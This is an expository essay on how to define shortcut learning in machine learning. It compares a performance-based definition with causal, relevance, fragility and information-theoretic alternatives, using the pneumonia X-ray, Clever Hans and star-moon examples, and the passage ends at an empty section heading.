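# Shortcut learning defined by out-of-distribution failure, and how the definition differs from judging reasoning irrational

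## Background: decision rules, training data and two kinds of test

In machine learning, shortcut learning means that a program learns a rule from its training examples that works on new examples of the same kind but fails when circumstances change. In a well-known case, a program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays scored very well at the hospitals that had supplied its training images, but a good part of that score came from details that revealed which hospital had taken the image. Saying that such a program gets its answers for the wrong reasons is different from saying that it fails elsewhere, and one can be true without the other.

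For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there also counted cases in which a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The researchers trained a neural network, a program with about seven million adjustable numbers, on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together and held back the Indiana images for testing.

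They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai.

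Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. These results do not prove that the pneumonia network used this information. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a model's internal representation can contain information about the hospital without the model relying on it.

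The better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied only how the pneumonia patients were divided between the two training hospitals. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
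| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the hospital carried no information about the disease and the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. With unequal rates, the home score rose and the Indiana score did not. (The Indiana column is shaky, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the columns is large in the lopsided cohorts.)

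Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write that the network predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That seems too strong. Knowing the hospital system can't help when every test image comes from the same one, yet the jointly trained network still scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was higher than both, so its performance did not collapse there. The network had learned something associated with diseased lungs, and on the pooled test it could also use the identity of the hospital system.

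All six radiology models in a 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, still did somewhat worse on outside data. A 2026 study of lung-cancer images, *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, showed the mechanism more directly. When the training data from a given medical centre included only one of two cancer types, networks stopped making mistakes on that type at that centre and made more mistakes on the other.

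### Labels, features and distributions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A label is the category that counts as correct for an input, and a training set is a collection of inputs with their labels. Training gradually adjusts the network's numbers so that its outputs match the labels more closely. The result is a decision rule, the relation between inputs and outputs that the trained model implements. Nobody writes this rule down or can simply read it from the network's seven million numbers. A feature is any property of the input that a decision rule can use, such as a word, a texture, a cloudy patch on a lung or a metal token in the corner.

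A distribution is the range of examples that a source could produce and how often each kind occurs. Developers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside before training. That part comes from the same distribution as the rest, so a test on it is an in-distribution test (many papers write "i.i.d. test", for "independent and identically distributed"). Such a test can reveal overfitting, where a network has fitted its training examples but gets new ones wrong. If a network relies on the hospital to predict pneumonia, the test cannot show this, because the hospital predicts pneumonia just as well in the set-aside images as in the training images.

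An out-of-distribution test takes its examples from a distribution that differs systematically from that of the training data. The test at Indiana was one. The tie between hospital and disease in the training data was a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but that the task is not meant to depend on. Testing at a single new hospital removes that link. People wanted the network to learn a rule based on the lungs. Researchers call such a rule the intended solution, and the taxonomy by Geirhos and his co-authors distinguishes shortcuts from it.

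How much an out-of-distribution test reveals depends on what it changes. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore appear in many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". A network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department and has no tube yet. Testing the network on untreated patients would expose this rule, even though testing it at a new hospital would not.

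Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from text, often from two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the input is a passage such as a film review, and the label marks the opinion as positive or negative. In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, and the label marks whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and leaves open "The man is famous".

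In language tasks, the features are words and their arrangement, and a single word can be enough to make a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues cite the language model BERT, which beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by picking up on the word "not". Its performance fell back to chance once researchers removed such surface cues from the data. Du, He and colleagues (2022) review many similar results in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested six types of shortcut on the larger language models of 2024. These models still relied on shortcuts to varying degrees, which significantly harmed their performance.

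### Where the idea came from

Psychologists encountered the problem in a horse named Hans. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, was exhibiting him in Germany. Hans seemed to add, spell and keep track of the calendar, mostly by tapping a hoof, and a commission of thirteen found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports asking the same kinds of question sometimes with a questioner who knew the answer and sometimes with nobody present who knew it. Shown cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. In another test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the sum.

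The cue was visual. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst traced the cue to a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head when the tapping reached the right number.

An earlier round with smaller blinders had worked less well because Hans strained to see around them. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could be sure whether he had managed to, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made the horse seem to need no visual help. Anyone testing a neural network can make the same mistake by using "different" data that still contains the old cue.

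In the other animal example in this literature, rats in a maze appeared to distinguish subtle shades of colour despite their crude colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and could no longer tell the shades apart once the experimenters controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues learned of this through a personal communication, not a published experiment, so it serves only as an illustration.

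Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning. Machine learning researchers used other names, including "dataset bias", "learning under covariate shift" and "the Clever Hans effect". In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros demonstrated dataset bias by training a classifier to name which of 12 image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, according to *Name that manufacturer* (2020), against 8% for guessing. A rerun, *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), found that larger and more varied collections can still be identified this way. Modern networks told three of them apart with 84.7% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped such cases under one term, shortcut learning, and argued that they were symptoms of a single problem.

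### Why training finds such rules

Training rewards any feature that helps a network match the labels, and once a simple predictor works, the usual objective does little to make the network learn others. Which feature the network relies on depends on two properties, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial data with two features, one of which matched the label 90% of the time, and made the other less predictive but easier to extract, for instance by scaling up its signal. They then compared each network's reliance on the easy feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. When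 its availability was high enough, they relied on it even if it was the worse predictor, and deeper networks did so more.

For a simplified two-layer network with a standard nonlinearity, the same researchers derive how the scale of a feature's signal trades off against its predictivity. Let *a* be that scale and *μ* the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, which grows with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when *a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂, so it can be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's scale is large enough. They prove that this effect does not occur in a purely linear network, whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs.

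Something similar happens with images. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and found that the background influenced the answers more than its predictive value warranted. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the errors on birds in the wrong surroundings. A hospital's signature that runs through most of an X-ray plausibly likewise influences a network more than a faint patch on one lung does.

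Work from 2026 revises this account in several places. Linear networks are not always exempt. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that a linear network also gives extra weight to a shortcut when most of the training examples cluster by it, provided the examples within each cluster vary. The extra weight disappears as that variation shrinks towards zero. The earlier proof assumed small variation, so the two results are compatible, but real data are closer to the conditions of the later one.

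Architecture may also affect which features a network uses. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with plain layered networks, using artificial features whose predictivity and availability could be set separately. Transformers coped better with unreliable features but worse with features that were hard to extract. With two features and at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive one. The models were small, and the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it is evidence against assuming that all networks favor easy features equally strongly under all conditions.

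The largest change concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A decision rule costs *L* bits to state, plus *D* extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions, so with *N* examples the total is *L* + *ND*. Take a simple rule S and a complex but more accurate rule C. The complex one becomes cheaper once

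*N* > (*L*_C − *L*_S) / (*D*_S − *D*_C).

Learning favours the shortcut below that number and the better predictor above it. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits in which colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with those observed in trained networks. With more data, the networks switched from colour to the shape of the digit. But when the images also carried intricate watermarks that predicted the label even better, still more data made the networks switch from shape to the watermarks, which are useless in a new setting. Collecting more data therefore helps only up to a point that depends on what else is in the images.

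Marty and colleagues also write that when examples are scarce, falling back on memorisation or a crude cue "is not a failure of the learner". They call memorisation the rational solution for a learner with so few examples. A network's solution can be rational in this sense and still fail the out-of-distribution test.

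## The definition: success in distribution, failure outside it

Failing an out-of-distribution test does not by itself make a rule a shortcut, since useless rules fail too. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define shortcuts using a taxonomy that starts with every decision rule a network could implement and excludes rules in stages. Shortcuts are the rules excluded only at the last stage.

The example is a toy problem of telling a star from a moon. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and contains one white shape. In the 4,000 training images, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. Moons are also smaller than stars.

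### Four nested sets of rules

The widest set contains all decision rules, however bad. A rule that answers "star" whenever it detects a white pixel belongs to this set but to none of the narrower ones. Both shapes have white pixels, so the rule always answers "star" and is right half the time.

Some of the possible rules fit the training images. These include rules that overfit, such as memorising all 4,000 images and guessing on any other.

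A smaller set of rules also passes the in-distribution test, including at least three very different ones here. A network can use the shape, the number of white pixels or the location. Each rule is right on every training image and every new image made in the same way, so more such images would not distinguish between them. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a network cannot infer from the training data which rule people had in mind.

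The innermost set contains the intended solution, which for most people is the rule that classifies by shape. This rule still works when the stars move or shrink. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but lies outside this set, and only an out-of-distribution test reveals the difference.

The researchers trained a plain network with three fully connected layers on these images, and it classified them all correctly. They then tested it on 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, about what guessing would give. A network that used shape would have kept its perfect score, and so would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were still smaller than the stars. This network had learned to use location and apparently no other useful feature.

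Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position and in this case averages the results over the whole canvas. It scored 100% on both sets. Its design stops it from using location, but its score doesn't show that it learned the intended solution. Counting white pixels would also have scored 100%, and a network that averages over the canvas can easily measure how much white there is. A test set with randomised sizes, which they mention as a way to catch pixel counting, would show whether the network was doing this. That test set would not catch a network that used the location rule if the stars and moons stayed in their usual quarters.

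### A worked example

Features in real data rarely agree with the label perfectly. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the images show stars and half show moons. Some drawings are sloppy, so shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every set of images. Location agrees 98% of the time in the training data. It agrees 95% of the time in a mildly shifted set, 50% in a second set, where it doesn't help predict the label, and 2% in a third, where stars and moons have nearly always swapped places.

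A rule that follows a single feature is right as often as that feature agrees with the label. A more cautious rule answers "star" only if shape and location both point to a star. Let *s* and *l* be the rates at which shape and location agree with the label, and *b* the rate at which both do. If these rates are the same for stars and moons, the cautious rule is right on a fraction *b* of the stars and *s* + *l* − *b* of the moons. Its overall accuracy is therefore (*s* + *l*)/2.

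| Rule | In-distribution test (location agrees 98%) | Mild shift (95%) | Location random (50%) | Location reversed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Location | 98% | 95% | 50% | 2% |
| Star only if both agree | 94% | 92.5% | 70% | 46% |

The location rule scores eight points higher than the shape rule on the in-distribution test, and no rule using only these two features can beat it. If the errors in shape and location are independent, location is right and shape is wrong on 9.8% of the training images, while the opposite happens on 1.8%. Anyone who wants the highest training accuracy should therefore follow location whenever the two conflict.

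Someone who tested only on the mild set would conclude that the location rule generalises well and that the shape rule is weaker. On the set with random locations, the location rule does no better than guessing. It fails more strangely on the reversed set, where it is wrong so consistently that swapping its answers would make 98% of them right.

The cautious rule shows most clearly how much the label "shortcut" depends on the test set. If failing means doing no better than chance, the rule passes when locations are random and fails when they are reversed, so the same rule is a shortcut by the second test but not by the first. How large a drop should count as failure is a question of measurement.

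*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation similar to this one, with colour in place of location. When colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and the test reversed the relation, a model trained in the standard way fell from about 99% accuracy to 14%. A rule that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. A rule that used only colour would have scored 2% on the reversed set, so the trained model must have used shape to some extent.

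In a standard benchmark of the same kind, a network sorts coloured handwritten digits into two groups. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no rule based on the digit alone can exceed 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one set and 80% in another, and in a third set the relation is reversed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that none of the standard methods scored above 10.5% on the reversed set, which is about what colour alone would give. Yet such methods do well when one of the other two sets is held back for testing, as *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) points out. In that work, adding a further set in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left a wide gap between the worst result and the typical one. Adding a set with the relation reversed 80% of the time nearly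 closed the gap.

### How much people have to choose

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations. They also write that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people use machine learning. If someone could state exactly what makes an animal a cow, a programmer could code that rule directly. The definition of a shortcut thus refers to a rule that usually nobody can state, though people can state some of the things it should do, such as giving the same answer wherever the star is.

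Two of the conditions that Geirhos and colleagues set for a good out-of-distribution test are a clear shift between the training and test distributions and a well-defined intended solution. Training a network on photographs and testing it on white noise meets the first condition but not the second, because white noise has no right answer for the network to miss.

Geirhos and colleagues also want a test on which most current models struggle. This condition is practical because researchers have limited time and there are endless uninteresting tests. But people who select tests because models fail them cannot use the results to estimate how often models fail on shifted data in general. A test may also stop meeting the condition as models improve, and Geirhos and colleagues expect tests to evolve along with the models.

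The definition requires choosing the distributions as well as the intended solution. Bell and Wang (2024) observe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that a rule can't generalise to every possible distribution. Every correlation fails in some distribution, so requiring complete generality would make all correlations spurious. In the worked example, if the drawings were so bad that shape was random while location still agreed 98% of the time, the shape rule would be the one that failed.

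Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers to find the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious. A paper could give several reasons. Failure to generalise was the most common, in 126 papers (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task in 104, harmful consequences in 80 and difference from human judgement in 53. Only 12 relied on causality, which is how statisticians usually define the term. Researchers who appealed to generalisation rarely specified which distributions they meant, using phrases such as "real-world scenarios". The choice of distribution matters because a correlation that holds in photographs from another city may fail in photographs from another continent.

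The definition refers only to performance, but people choose the task, the labels, the rule they want the model to learn and the data used to test for it. One might suspect that they are still judging the model's reasons and presenting that judgment as a test score.

The best reply is that researchers choose the task and the test set only once. After that, anybody can run the model and count its mistakes without deciding whether a particular answer had good grounds. Examiners also use judgement when they set the syllabus and the questions, but they don't have to judge how each candidate arrived at each answer. Two works from 2026 show how little choice can remain once the task and test set are fixed.

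*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, each instruction regularly appears with a particular, unrelated visual cue. The test swaps these pairings, so that instruction A appears with cue B and instruction B with cue A. The instruction determines the intended solution, so the researchers can measure shortcut use by counting how often the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue. They call this share the shortcut rate. A robot that attempts the right task but drops the object has failed without taking the shortcut, and accuracy alone would not distinguish the two kinds of failure.

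*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) provides a stricter case. Its models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better at finding the lowest value of a mathematical function. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale unevenly while keeping the order does not change how they search or which prediction is correct. Tanaka and colleagues tested the models by stretching the scale in this way, which they call the Rubber Ruler Test. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Stretching reduced R² from 0.85 to 0.23 for a model with all the usual features, while a model with only features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 both times.

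The right answer provably doesn't change here, so any drop in performance reveals a shortcut, and nobody has to judge which features are relevant. This argument fails for algorithms that use the values themselves. Stretching the values then changes which algorithm does better, and a drop may only mean that the model missed the change.

So the reply works to the extent that people can say in advance which changes leave the right answer the same. They can do this for stars on a canvas, but for X-rays they need a radiologist. This still takes judgement, but much less than judging every inference, and people with different interests can share it. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that a model's developers and its intended users should both help design the tests. However, a single oversight affects everything that follows. If nobody thinks of chest tubes, the test will pass a model that relies on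 them, no matter how often anyone runs it.

### Rival definitions

Researchers still routinely use the performance definition. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes shortcuts as spurious rules that hold within the training distribution and fail in the real world, and measures them by the accuracy a network loses on clean data. But Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, complain that the field has no unified formal definition. Several competing definitions exist, and they agree on the standard examples, which is probably why people rarely notice that they differ.

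Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define a shortcut by what the model uses. They call a correlation between a feature and the label spurious when the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Their main example is a network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds by the background instead of the bird.

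Under the definition by Steinmann and colleagues, a network can take a shortcut without ever failing. Suppose it identifies birds by their habitat and only ever sees them in their usual one. It then works everywhere it is used, so it takes no shortcut under the performance definition, but it still does under theirs. They distinguish correlations that exist in the world, like this one, from correlations that arise in collecting the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The signature will probably be missing from new pictures, and a network that relies on it would then fail, so both definitions would count it as a shortcut. Habitat is the harder case because its correlation with the type of bird persists in new pictures.

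Steinmann and colleagues also reject the definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024), which defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. They object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. This seems right if relevance is the criterion, but relevance depends on the task, as Steinmann and colleagues say themselves. If people wanted to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious feature.

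This definition requires more human judgement than the performance definition, because somebody has to decide which features are relevant. Bell and Wang give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A man poses with a fish he has caught, and the only label is "tench". By that label only the fish is relevant, though a person could reasonably consider the man relevant too.

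Other definitions refer to causes. *ShortKit-ML*, a set of tools for medical images, describes shortcut learning as the use of non-causal correlations that are predictive in training and unstable when the distribution shifts. But a non-causal correlation can also be stable. For example, the tidal range tends to be large on nights when the moon is bright. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon causes both, but Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from brightness reasonably well.

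Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this question on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics. For each task, they identified the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a larger set that arguably do. For diabetes, the stricter set included education and former smoking. They then trained models on one population and tested them on another. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the original population and in the new one. Adding features that the outcome causes, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can cause, improved accuracy in the new population.

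Some of this is due to missing information, since the strict set for diabetes had only 4 of 25 features, but the larger set had 17 and also did worse. Nastl and Hardt do not think the theory is wrong. Under its assumptions, a predictor built on causes has the best worst-case performance when everything else can change without limit. In the worked example, the shape rule's accuracy never falls below 90%, while the location rule's can fall to 2%. But the location rule does better as long as location agrees with the label more than 90% of the time, and most real shifts seem to be of this milder kind. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features came out ahead only when the shift was strong.

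*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines shortcut features using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A feature is a shortcut if at least one path connecting it to the outcome exists in training and is not conserved where people will use the model. This differs somewhat from the non-causal definition that Li and colleagues attribute to the paper. The paper's example is a network that diagnoses COVID-19 from X-rays. The disease clouds the lungs in every hospital, so cloudiness is not a shortcut feature. The disease also affects which hospital admits the patient, and each hospital puts its own watermark on its images. Both cloudiness and the watermark are therefore effects of the disease, but the path to the watermark breaks at a hospital that uses a different one.

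Bellamy and colleagues also allow the opposite case, in which a feature causes the outcome in training but not elsewhere. For example, if the ventilation in one hospital ward spreads an infection, the ward number indicates a real cause of infection there but is useless at the next hospital. The ward number is a shortcut by their definition, though not by the non-causal one. They acknowledge that "conserved" has no quantitative meaning yet, that whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on where people intend to use the model, and that only expert knowledge can distinguish shortcut features from others.

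Their definition also differs from the performance definition, although both concern what happens in other settings. Suppose that a network relies on cloudy lungs, and that a new hospital has an old scanner with grainy images. Radiologists can still diagnose the disease from these images, but the network cannot. It succeeded at the original hospital and failed a test that the intended solution would pass, so its rule is a shortcut by the performance definition. Bellamy and colleagues would find no shortcut feature, because the path from disease to cloudiness is intact. Their answer seems better in this case, since most people would say that the network relied on the right feature but could not detect it well enough.

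### Fragile features and formal criteria

Li and colleagues also list a definition by fragility, which they trace to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an image altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it. Let *y* be the label, written as +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*) the value of a feature for input *x*. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, and robust if this average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each image. A fragile feature is useful but not robust.

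"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that fragile features, which small changes to an image can alter, are real patterns in the data rather than accidents of training. The researchers altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified ordinary, unaltered test images well, so fragile features alone were enough to pass an in-distribution test.

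Fragile features, those that slight changes to the pixels can alter, are shortcuts by the performance definition if altered images count as a fair test. Geirhos and colleagues do regard adversarial attacks as a worst-case out-of-distribution test. Robust features can also be shortcuts. Slight changes to the pixels cannot move a star across the canvas, so its location is robust in this sense but is still a shortcut. Looking only for fragile features would therefore find one family of shortcuts but miss the most familiar ones.

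Two formal definitions from 2026 try to make the idea precise. Li and colleagues compare two features, α and β, by looking at pairs of inputs on which the features conflict. Take the pairs that differ in α and share β. For these, define

*S*_α is the share of input pairs for which the model gives both inputs the same answer, minus the share of pairs in which both inputs have the same label.

*S*_β is the same average over pairs that differ in β and share α. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if *S*_α < *S*_β, and the size of the bias is (*S*_β − *S*_α)/2. A low *S*_α means that differences in α lead the model to separate inputs that belong together.

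They define a core feature as one that always matches the label, and prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to anything. They also prove that if a core feature exists and the model's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, then some feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature. This makes the definition very broad. Even a network that errs at random on one image in a hundred, equally often in every setting, must have a shortcut feature. The network's own output qualifies as one, as long as the network sometimes gives each answer.

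The definition has another problem in the worked example, where whichever feature the model follows counts as the shortcut. Shape agrees with the label only 90% of the time, so there is no core feature. If the errors in shape and location are independent, then on the training distribution location counts as the shortcut for a model that follows location, with a bias of 0.16, and shape counts as the shortcut for a model that follows shape, with a bias of 0.84. The biases are more sensible on the set with random locations, where they are 0.82 for following location and 0.18 for following shape. On the reversed set they return to their training values, because the bias depends only on whether two inputs receive the same answer, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong groups the inputs in the same way as one that gets nearly everything right.

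Tanaka and colleagues divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must tell something about the label in training that the core part does not, and must tell nothing further where people use the model. In the notation of information theory, where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

*I*(label; spurious | core) > 0 in training, and *I*(label; spurious | core) = 0 in deployment.

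A model learns a shortcut when it relies on the spurious part. Suppose the shape looks like a star. In the worked example's training data, again with independent errors, the label is "star" with a probability of 99.8% if the location agrees and 15.5% if it does not, so location adds a good deal of information. On the set with random locations, the probability is 90% in either case, so the formula correctly classifies location as spurious. On the reversed set, the two probabilities are swapped. Location is just as informative as in training, so the second condition fails and the formula does not classify location as spurious, even though a model that follows it is right only 2% of the time.

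The table lists cases where these criteria give different answers, including at least one case for every pair of criteria. Each row omits any criterion that gives no clear answer.

| Case | Shortcut by the criterion of | No shortcut by the criterion of |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows location; location is random in the test | failure outside the distribution, irrelevance, non-causality, unconserved path, conflicting pairs, conditional independence | fragility |
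| Model follows location; location is reversed in the test | failure outside the distribution, irrelevance, non-causality, unconserved path, conflicting pairs | fragility, conditional independence |
| Model follows background; birds are always in their habitat | irrelevance, non-causality | failure outside the distribution, unconserved path, fragility, conflicting pairs, conditional independence |
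| Model predicts tides from moonlight, and any good predictor is welcome | non-causality | failure outside the distribution, irrelevance, unconserved path, conditional independence |
| Model uses cloudy lungs and fails on grainy images | failure outside the distribution | irrelevance, non-causality, unconserved path, conditional independence |
| Model slips at random, equally often everywhere | conflicting pairs | all the others |

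In the third row, the background always matches the label. Li and colleagues would therefore call it a core feature, but Steinmann and colleagues argue that a perfect correlation can still be spurious.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that enough data would remove the need for judgment, as the formulas might suggest. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "The pizza was amazing" correlate with positive labels. Matt Gardner and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, which treats the two words alike. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the opinion, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

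A label can also depend on a word without being correlated with it. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, "delicious" doesn't predict the label by itself, because "wasn't delicious" is as common as "was delicious". Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness and robustness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. For reviews, this includes knowing that some reviewers dislike pizza and that hardly any use "amazing" as a complaint.

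## Measuring shortcuts by comparing datasets

Researchers who draw stars and moons for a test know in advance which features a network could use. In ordinary text, any word or combination of words could be a shortcut, so researchers first have to find candidates. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues automated this search in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023), then applied the performance definition to each candidate.

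Haraguchi and colleagues open their abstract by calling shortcut reasoning "an irrational process of inference", but their method does not test whether an inference is irrational. Some earlier methods relied on people to judge whether what a model relied on made sense. Haraguchi and colleagues consider such judgements laborious and error-prone, and they adopt the definition by Geirhos and colleagues because it is "less subjective".

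### From one prediction to a trigger

The method starts with one input and the model's label for it. A procedure called input reduction masks the words one at a time, starting with those that contribute least to the prediction, until the label changes. The words still visible just before the change are the trigger. In the researchers' example, a sentiment model still labels a sentence negative when only "don't" and "like" remain. Masking one more word makes the label positive, so the method records the pattern ["don't", "like"] → negative.

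Let *w* be the trigger and *l* the label it seems to induce. The method then computes three numbers. Generality, *g*, is the percentage of out-of-distribution examples containing *w* to which the model gives the label *l*:

*g* = 100 × (examples with *w* that the model labels *l*) / (examples with *w*).

The second number uses in-distribution data and measures how often the label is right when the model gives it:

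*iid_acc* = 100 × (examples with *w* that the model correctly labels *l*) / (examples with *w* that the model labels *l*).

Despite its name, this is a precision and not an accuracy, because it ignores examples with the trigger that get some other label. The third number compares F1 scores. For a single label, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where the precision *P* is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and the recall *R* is the share of examples with that label that the model finds. Then

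Δ = F1(out-of-distribution examples with *w*) − F1(all out-of-distribution examples).

A pattern counts as a shortcut if *g* is above 50, *iid_acc* is above 70 and Δ is below minus five points. Haraguchi and colleagues also discard any trigger that appears in fewer than 100 out-of-distribution examples.

The researchers tested two versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. One did natural language inference. Its in-distribution data came from MNLI, a collection with 392,702 training pairs, and its out-of-distribution data came from ANLI, which people wrote to fool such models. The other sorted tweets by sentiment, with Amazon reviews as its out-of-distribution data. The table shows some of the shortcuts found. For the inference task, these are words in the second sentence of the pair.

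| Task | Pattern | *g* | *iid_acc* | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | "never" → contradiction | 80.3 | 99.3 | −9.0 |
| Inference | "soon" → neutral | 64.1 | 100.0 | −6.5 |
| Inference | "is", "always" → neutral | 60.8 | 96.6 | −5.2 |
| Inference | "not" → contradiction | 55.0 | 94.5 | −55.6 |
| Sentiment | "worst" → negative | 97.5 | 81.7 | −25.4 |
| Sentiment | "Excellent" → positive | 96.2 | 100.0 | −7.2 |
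| Sentiment | "Perfect" → positive | 96.0 | 88.6 | −12.9 |
| Sentiment | "poor" → negative | 87.1 | 76.0 | −12.9 |

Researchers already knew about the negations, which appear because the crowdworkers who wrote the pairs often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence. The patterns with "soon" and "is always" were new. In the sentiment task, almost every trigger was a word that expresses an opinion. Haraguchi and colleagues attribute this to the neutral reviews, which often mix praise and complaint, as in "I hate the wrapping, but it works pretty well". The model seems to classify such a review by only one of the two opinions.

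### Problems with the three numbers

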